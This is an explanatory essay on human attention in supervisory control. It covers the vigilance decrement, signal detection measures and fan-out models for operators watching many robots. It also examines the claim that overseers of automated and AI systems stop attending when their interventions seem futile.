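# Human Attention When One Operator Supervises Many Automated Systems

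## What the two claims say and how attention is measured

Supervisory control is work in which a person watches machines that run by themselves and steps in when something goes wrong. Staff in nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres have done it for decades, and people who look after fleets of robots now do it too. For example, an operator in a hospital basement might watch twenty delivery robots carry linen and medicines around the building. Most of the time the robots need no help, but any of them can fail without warning. One jams in a lift door, or another misidentifies a glass partition as open corridor and drives at it. No alarm sounds, because the robot's software has not detected the fault. The operator has a stop button for each robot and has to press the right one in time.

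There are two separate claims about why this operator might not press it. The first is that as a person gets more systems to watch, they pay less attention to each one. An operator with twenty robots looks at any given robot less often than an operator with five, and so misses more failures or catches them later. Engineers who work on this problem estimate a robot team's "fan-out", the number of robots one person can serve.

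The other claim, about futility, is that overseers stop paying attention when their interventions seem to make no difference. For example, the stop signal may usually reach the robot too late to prevent a collision, or the dispatch software may restart every robot the operator halts. After a few weeks of this, the operator may give up watching, however many robots there are. Psychologists often connect this with learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow repeated experience of events one cannot control.

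The two problems can occur separately. An operator with twenty robots and stop buttons that always work has too little attention for each robot, but doesn't learn that watching is pointless. That lesson can still be learned by an operator who has only one robot, if its stop button is dead. Reducing the number of robots helps only the first operator. People confuse the two claims because both problems lead to the same visible result, in which a robot fails in plain view and nobody presses the button. One staffing decision can also cause both problems. Going from five robots to twenty leaves less attention for each, and it also means that more failures are over before the operator gets to them, which teaches the operator that watching is pointless.

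### Mackworth's clock

Both claims rely on research into vigilance, which means staying attentive over a long period for rare and unpredictable signals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The research began during the Second World War, when British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their radar screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why.

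Mackworth built a controllable substitute for the radar screen, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times every 20 minutes. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break.

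*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes of the two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. The people who took a break after half an hour had fully recovered when they returned.

Another group watched for two hours while also waiting for a telephone message, which lowered their performance overall. After an hour the message came, telling them to try harder, and Shalev reports that their detection rose sharply. Nobody had rested, so tired eyes cannot explain all of the earlier loss. The call both interrupted and encouraged them, so it is harder to say why it helped. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, credit the interruption and note that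 urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The size of the decrement is often overstated. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies in which people watched for one simple visual signal. The average loss was about ten percentage points, with half occurring within 15 minutes and nearly all within 35. The loss was much larger on some tasks, especially those that kept the eyes moving, such as following a continuously sweeping clock hand. Teichner attributed the extra loss to eye fatigue.

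### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to respond

The simplest measure of attention is the hit rate, the share of real signals that the operator reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the operator reports as signals. Detection latency, the time between a signal's appearance and the operator's response, matters at least as much when something is moving. An operator who takes forty seconds to notice that a robot is heading for the glass scores a hit even if the robot has already broken it. In the clock-and-lights experiments of the 1950s that Klein and Feltmate review, operators detected fewer signals and responded more slowly as a watch went on, and an early survey concluded that both trends reflected the same underlying change.

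A falling hit rate by itself does not reveal what has gone wrong. Signal detection theory, which researchers brought into this field in the early 1960s, separates two possibilities. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell signals from everything else. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer wants before saying "signal". The usual formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

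where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means that the observer is reluctant to respond. (Many papers report the criterion as β instead. For a given sensitivity it rises with the same reluctance.)

Suppose that in each half hour the hospital operator sees 100 real failures and 100 healthy robots that merely look odd. That is far more than any real post would produce, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. In the first half hour the operator stops 84 of the failing robots and 16 of the healthy ones. In the second, the hit rate drops to 69 percent. Here are three ways that could come about:

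| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later: more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later: discriminates less well | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later: looks away 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The cautious operator sees as well as before but is more reluctant to report a jam. The operator in the third row can no longer tell a jam from a pause. The operator in the last row judges exactly as well as in the first half hour when looking at the screen, but is looking elsewhere during nearly a fifth of the events. In the formulas, those lapses appear as slightly lower sensitivity and slightly more caution, although neither has changed. Klein and Feltmate point out that, across the literature, a spell with no responses is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with poorer sensitivity. This matters a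 great deal for the futility claim, because an overseer who has stopped trying will produce such spells.

Very low false-alarm rates cause a related problem. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. If people become more cautious during such a task, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall further, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even though only their caution has changed. Real monitoring posts may well have the same problem, since operators who rarely stop any robot will make few false alarms by stopping a healthy one.

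Views on the main cause of the decrement have shifted over time. Reviews in the 1970s attributed it to growing caution in most cases. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity declined in the great majority of them. More recent studies estimate lapses separately by fitting curves to detection at different signal strengths. The first such study, in 2021, found caution, lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies with the same method confirmed only the caution and the lapses. These two causes now have firmer support, but Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to dismiss sensitivity loss for all tasks, which seems fair given how much the tasks differ.

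### A low level is different from a decline

An operator who catches 60 percent of failures in the first five minutes and 60 percent two hours later has no vigilance decrement, but is still missing two failures in five. Adams and his associates found a similar pattern in experiments in the 1960s. Their participants watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports little or no decrement but overall detection that was "far from perfect".

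The numbers claim is mainly about the level of performance. Twenty robots should be harder to cover than five from the first minute of the shift, and whether performance then falls faster is a separate question. Teichner's data suggest that level deserves more attention than decline. Starting detection rates in those studies ranged from below 40 percent to above 90, while detection fell by only about ten points on average over the watch. Hardly any of the studies had measured the starting level properly, so Teichner had to use the best score from the first half hour instead. That could exaggerate the later fall if an early score was lucky, or understate it if the score was an average over the full thirty minutes, which would hide any decline within them.

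Losing the motivation to watch can produce either pattern. An operator who discovers halfway through a shift that the stop button does nothing may show a decline, while one who found out last month has already given up and shows low, flat attention from the start.

An operator can also have too much to do or too little. Overload means that the task demands more than the operator can deliver, and underload means that it demands so little that the operator becomes bored or distracted. The hospital post can produce both in one afternoon, when nothing happens for two hours and then three robots jam at once. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, describe the theories that go with each. In overload theories, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources, while in underload theories it is monotonous and lowers arousal. They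 add an "opportunity-cost" account, in which people move their attention elsewhere once continued watching no longer seems worth the effort. Of these accounts, it is the closest to the futility claim.

Each of these mechanisms can produce the same missed signal. Rann and Almor had 123 students watch for targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes, and varied the rate of targets to distinguish between the theories. The declines differed between measures and between the fast and slow conditions, and Rann and Almor endorsed a mixture of all three accounts. Since a controlled experiment could not isolate one cause, an incident report from a control room is unlikely to provide enough evidence to do so.

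### In the loop, on the loop, and complacent

The operator's formal role affects what a lapse in attention looks like. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a robot waits at the lift until the operator clicks "proceed". A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, as in the post described at the start. An inattentive person in the loop keeps clicking, which leaves a record of approvals that looks like diligence. An inattentive person on the loop leaves no record, but an attentive person also leaves none when nothing needs overriding. To learn whether someone on the loop is watching, an investigator needs real failures, planted failures, or a direct measure such as where the person's eyes are pointing.

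Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Glancing at a robot once an hour is sensible if it fails once in ten years and the failure is harmless, but complacent if it fails every week. Complacency differs from futility in that a complacent operator expects nothing to go wrong, whereas an operator who has given up may fully expect trouble and doubt that pressing the button would help.

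### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical and other process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why so many people end up in posts like this one. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. One of those tasks is watching the automation for rare faults. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible".

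The word "impossible" is stronger than the evidence allows. An average loss of ten percentage points leaves most operators still catching most of what they caught at the beginning, though that loss is serious where one missed fault can destroy a plant.

The rest of Bainbridge's argument does not depend on the half-hour figure. Bainbridge doubted that adding an alarm would solve the problem, because someone would have to notice when the alarm stopped working. Making operators write down readings does not guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time, which comes close to complacency, though Bainbridge did not use the term. Good automation can also mask a developing fault by correcting for it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems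 to "fail obviously", which the hospital robots do not do.

The operator may also lack the competence to judge the computer's decisions. A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator has to check those decisions but cannot do so in real time, and can only tell whether the results look generally acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has little basis for overruling it. The skills needed to take over by hand also fade from lack of use.

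Bainbridge also called such a job one of the worst kinds for the person doing it, "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant, according to Bainbridge, operators working at night would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager was there.

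## Why attention to each system should fall as their number grows

An operator can look closely at only one robot at a time, so each added robot leaves less time for the others. Engineers have calculated how many robots one person can serve before running out of time, at least when the robots call for help. Silent failures, like those in the hospital, need a separate calculation, which gives much worse results. Both calculations assume that the operator's concentration holds up, and psychologists disagree about whether extra robots would weaken or strengthen it.

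### Fan-out

Robots that can run by themselves for a while leave the operator free to deal with others. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe that freedom with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run without human attention, on average, before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring its performance back up. Suppose a delivery robot runs for 90 seconds between instructions, and giving it the next instruction takes 10 seconds. During those 90 seconds the operator can serve nine other robots, and then the first one needs attention again. Fan-out is therefore

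FO = NT / IT + 1 = 90 / 10 + 1 = 10

where NT is neglect time, IT is interaction time, and the added one is the robot the operator served first.

Ten is also the smallest team that keeps this operator fully occupied. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes people who teach robot arms by taking over parts of a task while planning software handles the rest. The minimum number of arms needed to keep the teacher from ever sitting idle is one plus the ratio of the person's working rate to the software's. The same formula gives ten for the delivery robots. The operator has a few idle seconds in each round with nine robots, and robots start to wait once there are eleven.

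The number of robots one operator can supervise depends on the required standard of performance as well as on the robots. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher performance threshold shortens neglect time, so a hospital that tolerates robots standing idle in corridors can give each operator more of them. Clutter also shortens neglect time. The equation assumes that the robots work independently, but robots that share a lift do not, because one that jams in the door delays all the others.

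Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first tried placing simulated robots at random spots with random goals and timing how long each one made progress. These times were much longer than in actual use, because operators redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end and gave them shorter tasks, not trusting them with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command, and divided it by interaction time. For a robot that keeps working while the operator attends to it, this gives the same result as the formula above.

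They also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots. Before giving a command, the operator has to review all the robots and choose one, recall what it was doing, and work out what has gone wrong. Reviewing takes longer with more robots. If each robot adds only half a second to every 10-second interaction, the operator in the example can serve seven robots, not ten.

### Queues and unnoticed problems

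The basic equation requires perfect timing. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo explain in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010) that the idealised operator turns to each robot the moment its performance falls to the lower threshold, leaves the moment its performance reaches the upper one, and never gets distracted. They call this a severe limitation, since people rarely behave that way.

Real robots also tend to need help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the resulting wait time, WT, to the equation:

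FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each interaction comes after an average wait of 10 seconds, the limit falls from ten robots to 90 / 20 + 1 = 5.5. The formula counts the wait as operator time, as if every interaction took 20 seconds. This seems to overstate the effect of queues, because the operator is doing useful work on one robot while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as a more conservative upper limit. The wait also grows with the number of robots, because several are more likely to need help at once, so an average wait measured with four robots will be too low for ten.

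Robots also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness. They had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, with one of four levels of computer help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in an easier session and 72 percent in a harder one. Putting the waits from the harder session into the equation lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the kind of help. The smallest drop, 36 percent, came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. People whose software suggested ways to relieve future bottlenecks fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

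Only three people used each version, though, and the number of drones never changed, so the test can't show how waiting grows as drones are added. It also measured unawareness by inactivity, so someone studying the map without clicking would presumably have been counted as unaware.

A person who is busy all the time may also work badly. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the original example, the operator is busy 70 percent of the time with seven robots and 100 percent with ten.

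### Faults that nobody announces

All these versions of fan-out rely on the operator eventually finding out that a robot needs help. In research systems, the robot usually alerts the operator. In Crandall and Cummings's *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), people sent simulated robots through a maze, and a warning appeared beside a robot's button when the robot reached its goal or needed help identifying an object. No warning meant that the software had judged the robot's progress satisfactory. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots detect their own problems and either join a queue for the operator or carry on without help.

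*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies a similar model to software agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent that lacks a piece of information submits a question and continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it finds the answer in existing records, it withdraws the question. Here too, the machine has to detect that something is missing, so a robot that has mistaken a glass partition for open corridor will not ask for help.

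The correction for unnoticed problems includes the time before the operator notices, but only as a delay before an interaction that eventually happens. If the robot hits the glass after ten seconds, that interaction never happens. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024), a review of experiments with one operator and several robots, describes a 2014 model by Breslow and colleagues that adds the time available to solve a robot's problem before damage occurs, which is the limit that matters most for silent faults.

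In an invented example, the operator looks at each robot in turn for 5 seconds and does nothing else. Each robot fails silently once per 1,000 hours, and the operator must see the failure within 10 seconds to prevent an accident. The operator recognises every failure on sight, and the stop button always works.

With N robots, a full round takes 5N seconds. The operator catches a robot's failure if it begins during the 5-second look at that robot or in the 10 seconds before the next look. These periods total 15 seconds per round, so with three or more robots, the operator catches 15/(5N), or 3/N, of the failures.

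| Robots | Length of a round | Failures per 1,000 hours | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 s | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 s | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 50 s | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 100 s | 20 | 15% | 3 | 17 |

This operator is as attentive with twenty robots as with three, and catches the same number of failures. The extra seventeen robots add seventeen failures, so the operator misses seventeen. Four operators with five robots each would catch twelve of the twenty failures. Detection also takes longer with more robots. If a failure stays visible until someone sees it, the average delay is 8 seconds with five robots and 45 seconds with twenty.

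The operator can completely cover at most 10 / 5 + 1 = 3 robots, which is the permitted delay divided by the length of a look, plus one. This formula has the same form as fan-out, with the permitted delay in place of neglect time. If failures took a minute to become dangerous, the operator could cover thirteen robots completely and would catch 65 percent of failures with twenty. With the original ten-second delay, cutting each look to 2.5 seconds would raise the share of failures caught with twenty robots from 15 to 25 percent, provided that 2.5 seconds is long enough to recognise a jam.

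Real operators don't look at robots in strict rotation. One who picked the next robot at random would do worse, catching only about 70 percent of failures with three robots. An experienced operator who kept an eye on the robots nearest the glass could do much better than 3/N. The rule also overestimates the share of failures caught, because it assumes the operator has nothing else to do. Suppose the robots also need the routine instructions from the fan-out example, 10 seconds of work after every 90 seconds of running. Five robots take up half the operator's time, so a round of looking takes about 50 seconds instead of 25, and the share of silent failures caught drops from 60 percent to about 30. At the full fan-out of ten, instructions take up all the operator's time, and the operator would notice a silent failure only by luck, while giving that robot an instruction.

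### Whether concentration would hold up

So far we have assumed that the operator stays equally alert throughout the shift. That is unlikely, because people tend to get worse at detecting problems the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Theories of the decrement disagree about how adding robots would affect it.

Overload theories, also known as resource theories, attribute the fall in detection during a shift to depleted mental resources. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that these are specific resources for controlling attention, not willpower in general. An operator with more robots has more to scan and remember, so these resources should run down sooner and detection should fall more steeply.

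The best support for these theories is that people find watching hard. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students inspect images of electronic parts for 50 minutes. Half pressed a key for each damaged part, and the others pressed it for each good part and did nothing for damaged ones. Other psychologists had designed this second procedure to make responding routine and mindless. Detection declined in both groups, and both rated the workload equally high, far above that of a simple card-sorting task. If detection had declined because people withdrew their effort, the second group should have found the work easier.

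However, high ratings of effort don't show that anything ran out, because keeping one's mind on something dull is also hard work. Both groups were less engaged than the card sorters, which fits the rival view fairly well, but the card sorters had worked for only four minutes.

That rival view is underload, in which a bored operator's attention drifts to private thoughts, so adding robots should reduce the decrement, at least up to a point. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a brain-stimulation study, explains that the two theories therefore make opposite predictions about the same change. Researchers can test them by varying how many tasks people do at once. Experiments have supported both theories. Some found a larger decrement under higher demands, especially in people short of sleep, while Hemmerich and colleagues cite others in which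 people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks together.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to reconcile these findings in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They proposed that the total supply of attention stays constant, and that the mind wanders unless a person actively keeps it on the task. That control weakens over time, so more of the supply goes to unrelated thoughts. On this account, adding robots could help or hurt, because they might hold the operator's interest but would leave less attention to spare whenever the mind wandered.

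Kurzban, Myers and colleagues reject depletion altogether in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013). In their model, the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else the person could be doing, such as daydreaming or looking at a phone. Adding robots should help only if it makes an hour of watching more worthwhile. In the invented example it doesn't, because an hour of watching prevents the same number of accidents with twenty robots as with three. Whether the operator believes pressing the button works should also affect how worthwhile watching seems.

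Rann and Almor also predict from this model that when people have several things to do, their performance will improve on one task while it declines on another. An operator supervising a robot fleet would then keep up with some robots and abandon the rest. Average detection across the fleet could hide this completely.

Money has a strong effect on the decrement, which is hard to explain by simple depletion because offering money shouldn't restore a resource that has run out. In three experiments in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), keeping people's motivation constant could eliminate the decline. The threat of a large loss worked most reliably, particularly in people who had already done the task for ten minutes. The results were mixed for people without that practice. A defender of resource theory could reply that people have a reserve and use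 it only when the stakes justify it. Hemmerich and colleagues describe such a model, in which the reserve is glycogen stored in the brain, but say that it needs more testing.

In *Advances in vigilance research*, an introduction to a collection of new studies, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single theory fully explains the vigilance decrement. Nobody can therefore predict from theory alone whether adding a tenth robot will make an operator's attention fade faster.

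### How extra systems could help

Silent failures are far too rare to support the argument that more systems might improve attention by giving the operator something to respond to. The students in Grier and colleagues' study saw one damaged part a minute, and signals typically make up 2 to 5 percent of events in laboratory studies. In the invented example, an operator with twenty robots gets one silent failure every 50 hours. That is twenty times as often as with a single robot, but many working weeks would still pass without one.

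Routine requests are much more frequent. By the fan-out figures, one robot needs an instruction every 100 seconds, while five need one every 20 seconds on average. These requests should keep the operator looking at the screen, and an occasional interruption may restore attention, as the telephone message seems to have done in Mackworth's experiment. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a recent study in which performance declined under both low and high mental load but held steady in between, although other studies have not always reproduced this. If the pattern is real, the effect of adding a robot depends on how many the operator already has.

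However, relief from boredom would have to be very large to make up for the lost coverage. In the table, going from five robots to twenty lowers the share of failures caught by 45 percentage points from the first minute of the shift, so eliminating Teichner's average decrement of ten points would make up for less than a quarter of the loss. Going from one robot to three doesn't reduce coverage, and the operator might well watch better with more to do.

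## The argument that people stop attending when they cannot make a difference

So far, the operator in the examples has always kept looking at the robots. The futility claim is that in some posts the operator will stop. It rests on a chain of premises, any of which could be wrong:

1. Paying attention is costly. It is tiring, and it takes time that the person could spend on something else.
2. People accept that cost where they expect their attention to change something they care about.
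3. In some oversight posts, watching and intervening change very little.
4. The people in those posts come to realise this.
5. They therefore attend less.
6. Because they attend less, they intervene later and less often, so the oversight has even less effect than before.

The last step means the problem can make itself worse. In the earlier example of silent failures, an operator with five robots pressed the button in time for 60 percent of the failures. Suppose missing the other 40 percent discourages the operator so much that they start spending half of each shift on a phone. Checking all five robots now takes about twice as long, and the operator presses the button in time for only about 30 percent of failures, so they have more reason to give up than before.

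### Who has made it

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, come closest to making this argument about weapons. They expect future autonomous weapons to outperform people at many critical tasks, such as telling combatants from non-combatants, and warn that operators who contribute very little to such a system "may feel less motivated". Operators might instead try to be more involved and interfere more than necessary. Douer and Meyer think either reaction would probably make the whole system perform worse. They discuss these reactions in two sentences of a paper about measuring responsibility and offer no evidence for them there.

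Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) made an earlier version of this argument, about pilots, in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*. They suggested that automation weakens the sense of agency, the experience of causing events through one's own actions, and that this could help explain why supervisors cope badly when automation fails. They thought researchers had paid less attention to this because they focused on the usual explanations, such as complacency and the vigilance decrement. Their proposal is about how well people supervise in general, and doesn't specifically predict that supervisors will stop watching.

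In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth applies the idea to people who oversee AI. He writes that people become more motivated when they feel they can influence an outcome, even if the task is boring, and that losing this feeling weakens both their motivation and their sense of responsibility. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, reach a similar conclusion without relying on psychology, by asking what it would cost to pay someone to check a machine that is nearly always right.

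### Why effort should depend on effect

The idea that people work harder when they expect results is much older than research on AI oversight. In 1964 the psychologist Victor Vroom proposed expectancy theory, which is often written as

motivation = E × I × V

where E (expectancy) is the person's belief that effort will lead to good performance, I (instrumentality) is the belief that good performance will lead to some outcome, and V (valence) is how much the person wants that outcome. For an operator with a dead stop button, E may be high, because looking harder does reveal more jams. V may be very high too, since nobody wants a robot to hit a patient. But I is zero, so the product is zero, and raising the stakes doesn't help.

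A more recent theory, the expected value of control, adds the cost of mental effort. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, describe people as choosing the amount of effort that gives the largest difference between payoff and cost. In simplified form,

EVC(u) = R × P(u) − C(u)

where u is the amount of effort, R is the value of the outcome, P(u) is the chance of getting it with that much effort, and C(u) is what the effort costs. What matters is how steeply P rises with effort. If the robots nearly always arrive safely, P is high, but it is almost as high when nobody is watching. The theory also predicts that people will try harder as a task gets harder, but only up to the point where trying no longer helps.

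Frömer and colleagues tested this with the Stroop task, in which people respond to the colour of a printed word and ignore what the word says. Before each word, a cue told them whether they could win ten cents or a dollar, and whether winning would depend on a fast, correct answer or on a weighted coin flip. The researchers set the odds of the coin flip so that people could expect to win equally often either way. People responded faster when their performance counted, by about 15 milliseconds in the first study (21 people) and 6 milliseconds in the second (44 people), and they were no less accurate. The pattern was the same in a third study of 35 people, which used four levels of reward and four levels of how much performance counted.

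The effect is in the direction the futility argument predicts, but it is tiny. Responses in the second study took around 650 milliseconds, so people who knew their effort was pointless slowed down by about one percent. They also had little else to do between words, whereas an operator on a night shift could look at a phone. The experiment shows that people take efficacy into account even over a few seconds, but not whether they would stop paying attention altogether.

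The study also leaves out a step, because the cue told people whether their effort would count, and real operators have to work that out for themselves.

### Learned helplessness and its reversal

Learned helplessness is the best-known theory about how animals and people learn that their actions have no effect. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reviewed the research that followed a 1967 finding that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe the experiment that identified lack of control as the cause. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one of these and got the same shocks, which ended when its partner pressed the panel. A third group got no shocks. Later, all the dogs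 could escape shocks by jumping over a low hurdle. Dogs from the first and third groups learned to do this, but dogs from the second did not.

The original theory was that animals compare two probabilities. An act A has no effect on an outcome O when

P(O | A) = P(O | not A)

that is, when the outcome is equally likely with and without the act. Maier and Seligman argued that the dogs had learned this equality and expected it to hold in the future, which undermined their motivation to try and made it harder for them to learn that jumping worked.

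The second probability is hard for an overseer to learn. Suppose that 70 percent of robots heading for the glass correct themselves, and that the stop button does nothing. An operator who always presses the button will see 70 percent of the robots avoid the glass, and may well conclude that it works. To find out whether it does, the operator would sometimes have to leave it alone, which a conscientious operator won't do. A working button can also look useless. If the operator presses it only when a crash is already likely, crashes will follow presses more often than inaction.

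The researchers behind the theory have since reversed it. According to Baratta and colleagues, prolonged exposure to something aversive produces passivity directly, by strongly activating serotonin neurons in the brainstem, so the passivity is not learned. Animals instead learn that they have control, and the prefrontal circuits that detect control then quieten that response. This helps explain why the passivity lasted only two or three days, which was hard to explain under the original theory. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the reversal, welcomes the use of brain research to test a psychological theory but finds the evidence for the new version still insufficient.

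Learned helplessness gives the futility argument only limited support. An operator who ignores a broken button is correctly judging that pressing it does nothing. The operator would show learned helplessness by still not pressing it after the hospital repaired it. The revised theory fits even less well, because it starts with prolonged exposure to something like electric shock, and most monitoring is only dull. The comparison of probabilities is still useful because it defines exactly what having no effect means.

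### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to set out when a person can reduce the risks of an AI system. They proposed four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when.
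- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose mind wanders because overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull fails this condition.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, people who meet the first three conditions are morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and also has the right intentions. Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the job.

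According to the futility argument, these conditions also affect one another over time. Someone who has no power to change the outcome may eventually stop intending to. That would be a reason to worry about a button that doesn't work even if the hospital plans to fix it next month. For a similar reason, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that overseers need motivation as well as understanding and control.

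Sterz and colleagues also distinguish options that don't work, which they call "pseudo-options", from options that are merely unattractive. Their examples of pseudo-options are a malfunctioning stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A button that halts an entire production line is a real option, even if nobody likes to use it. This distinction helps to separate four situations in which overseers might feel that they make no difference.

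### When the override comes too late

Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has only a split second to override a system may not be able to press the button at all. In that case, the overseer really cannot make a difference. The same can be true of the hospital's robots, when one turns towards the glass from a metre away and the stop signal takes two seconds to arrive.

However, an operator who can't stop a robot at the last moment may still be able to see the trouble coming. If the robot drifts off course for half a minute first, an operator who watches early enough can still act in time. Presses can also come too late because inattention has made the operator slow, as in the example of the phone. An operator who gives up in that case wrongly concludes that the job itself makes it impossible to press in time.

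Some evidence suggests that people notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. But these are judgements about responsibility, and people could make them even if they had watched the drone with full attention.

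### When the system is almost never wrong

Here the button works, and pressing it at the right moment would prevent an accident, but that moment rarely comes. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) build on Bastani and Cachon's work to analyse this problem mathematically for people who check an AI system's answers.

In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, catches a share q(e) of the errors, and bears a cost c(e). The final answer is therefore right with probability 1 − p + p·q(e). If the worker earns R for each right answer, the worker's expected gain is

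R[1 − p + p·q(e)] − c(e)

Suppose a worker who puts in effort e catches a share e of the AI's errors, and this effort costs the worker e²/2, in the same units as pay. If the worker earns R per right answer and the AI is wrong with probability p, the worker gains most by choosing e = Rp, up to the maximum of 1. To get the worker to catch half of the errors, the employer has to pay 5 per right answer if the AI is wrong one time in ten, and 500 if it is wrong one time in a thousand. Complete attention costs the worker only 0.5.

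Yin and colleagues proved that this holds more generally. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, maintaining a given level of effort costs at least a constant divided by p. More complex payments based on accuracy may grow more slowly, but they still grow without limit as p approaches zero. Ordinary spot checks don't solve this, because a worker who approves everything will pass nearly all of them.

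The model assumes that the worker knows p exactly, so this worker is not complacent in the sense of overestimating the machine. Watching is still valuable to the employer, who may lose a great deal from a single missed error, but it pays the worker badly. Planting errors on purpose changes the worker's incentive. If a share ρ of the items contain planted errors and the worker earns a bonus b for catching each one, the best effort level in the same example is ρb, whatever the AI's own error rate. A bonus of 10 on 5 percent of items would get the worker to catch half of the errors, at an average cost of 0.25 per item. This calculation assumes that the worker can't tell which errors are planted.

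Real workers have to guess p, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how their misjudgements of an AI system's capability affect their effort. Their guesses may also get worse over time. A person who has stopped looking finds no errors, which makes the system seem even more reliable. Sterz and colleagues connect this with "learned carelessness", which can develop when neglecting to check has no bad consequences for a while.

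### When the result is never seen

An overseer who reports a fault might never hear what became of the report. Someone may have fixed the fault the same day, so the report may only seem futile. But the overseer would also hear nothing if everybody ignored the reports, and so has reason to doubt that they make a difference.

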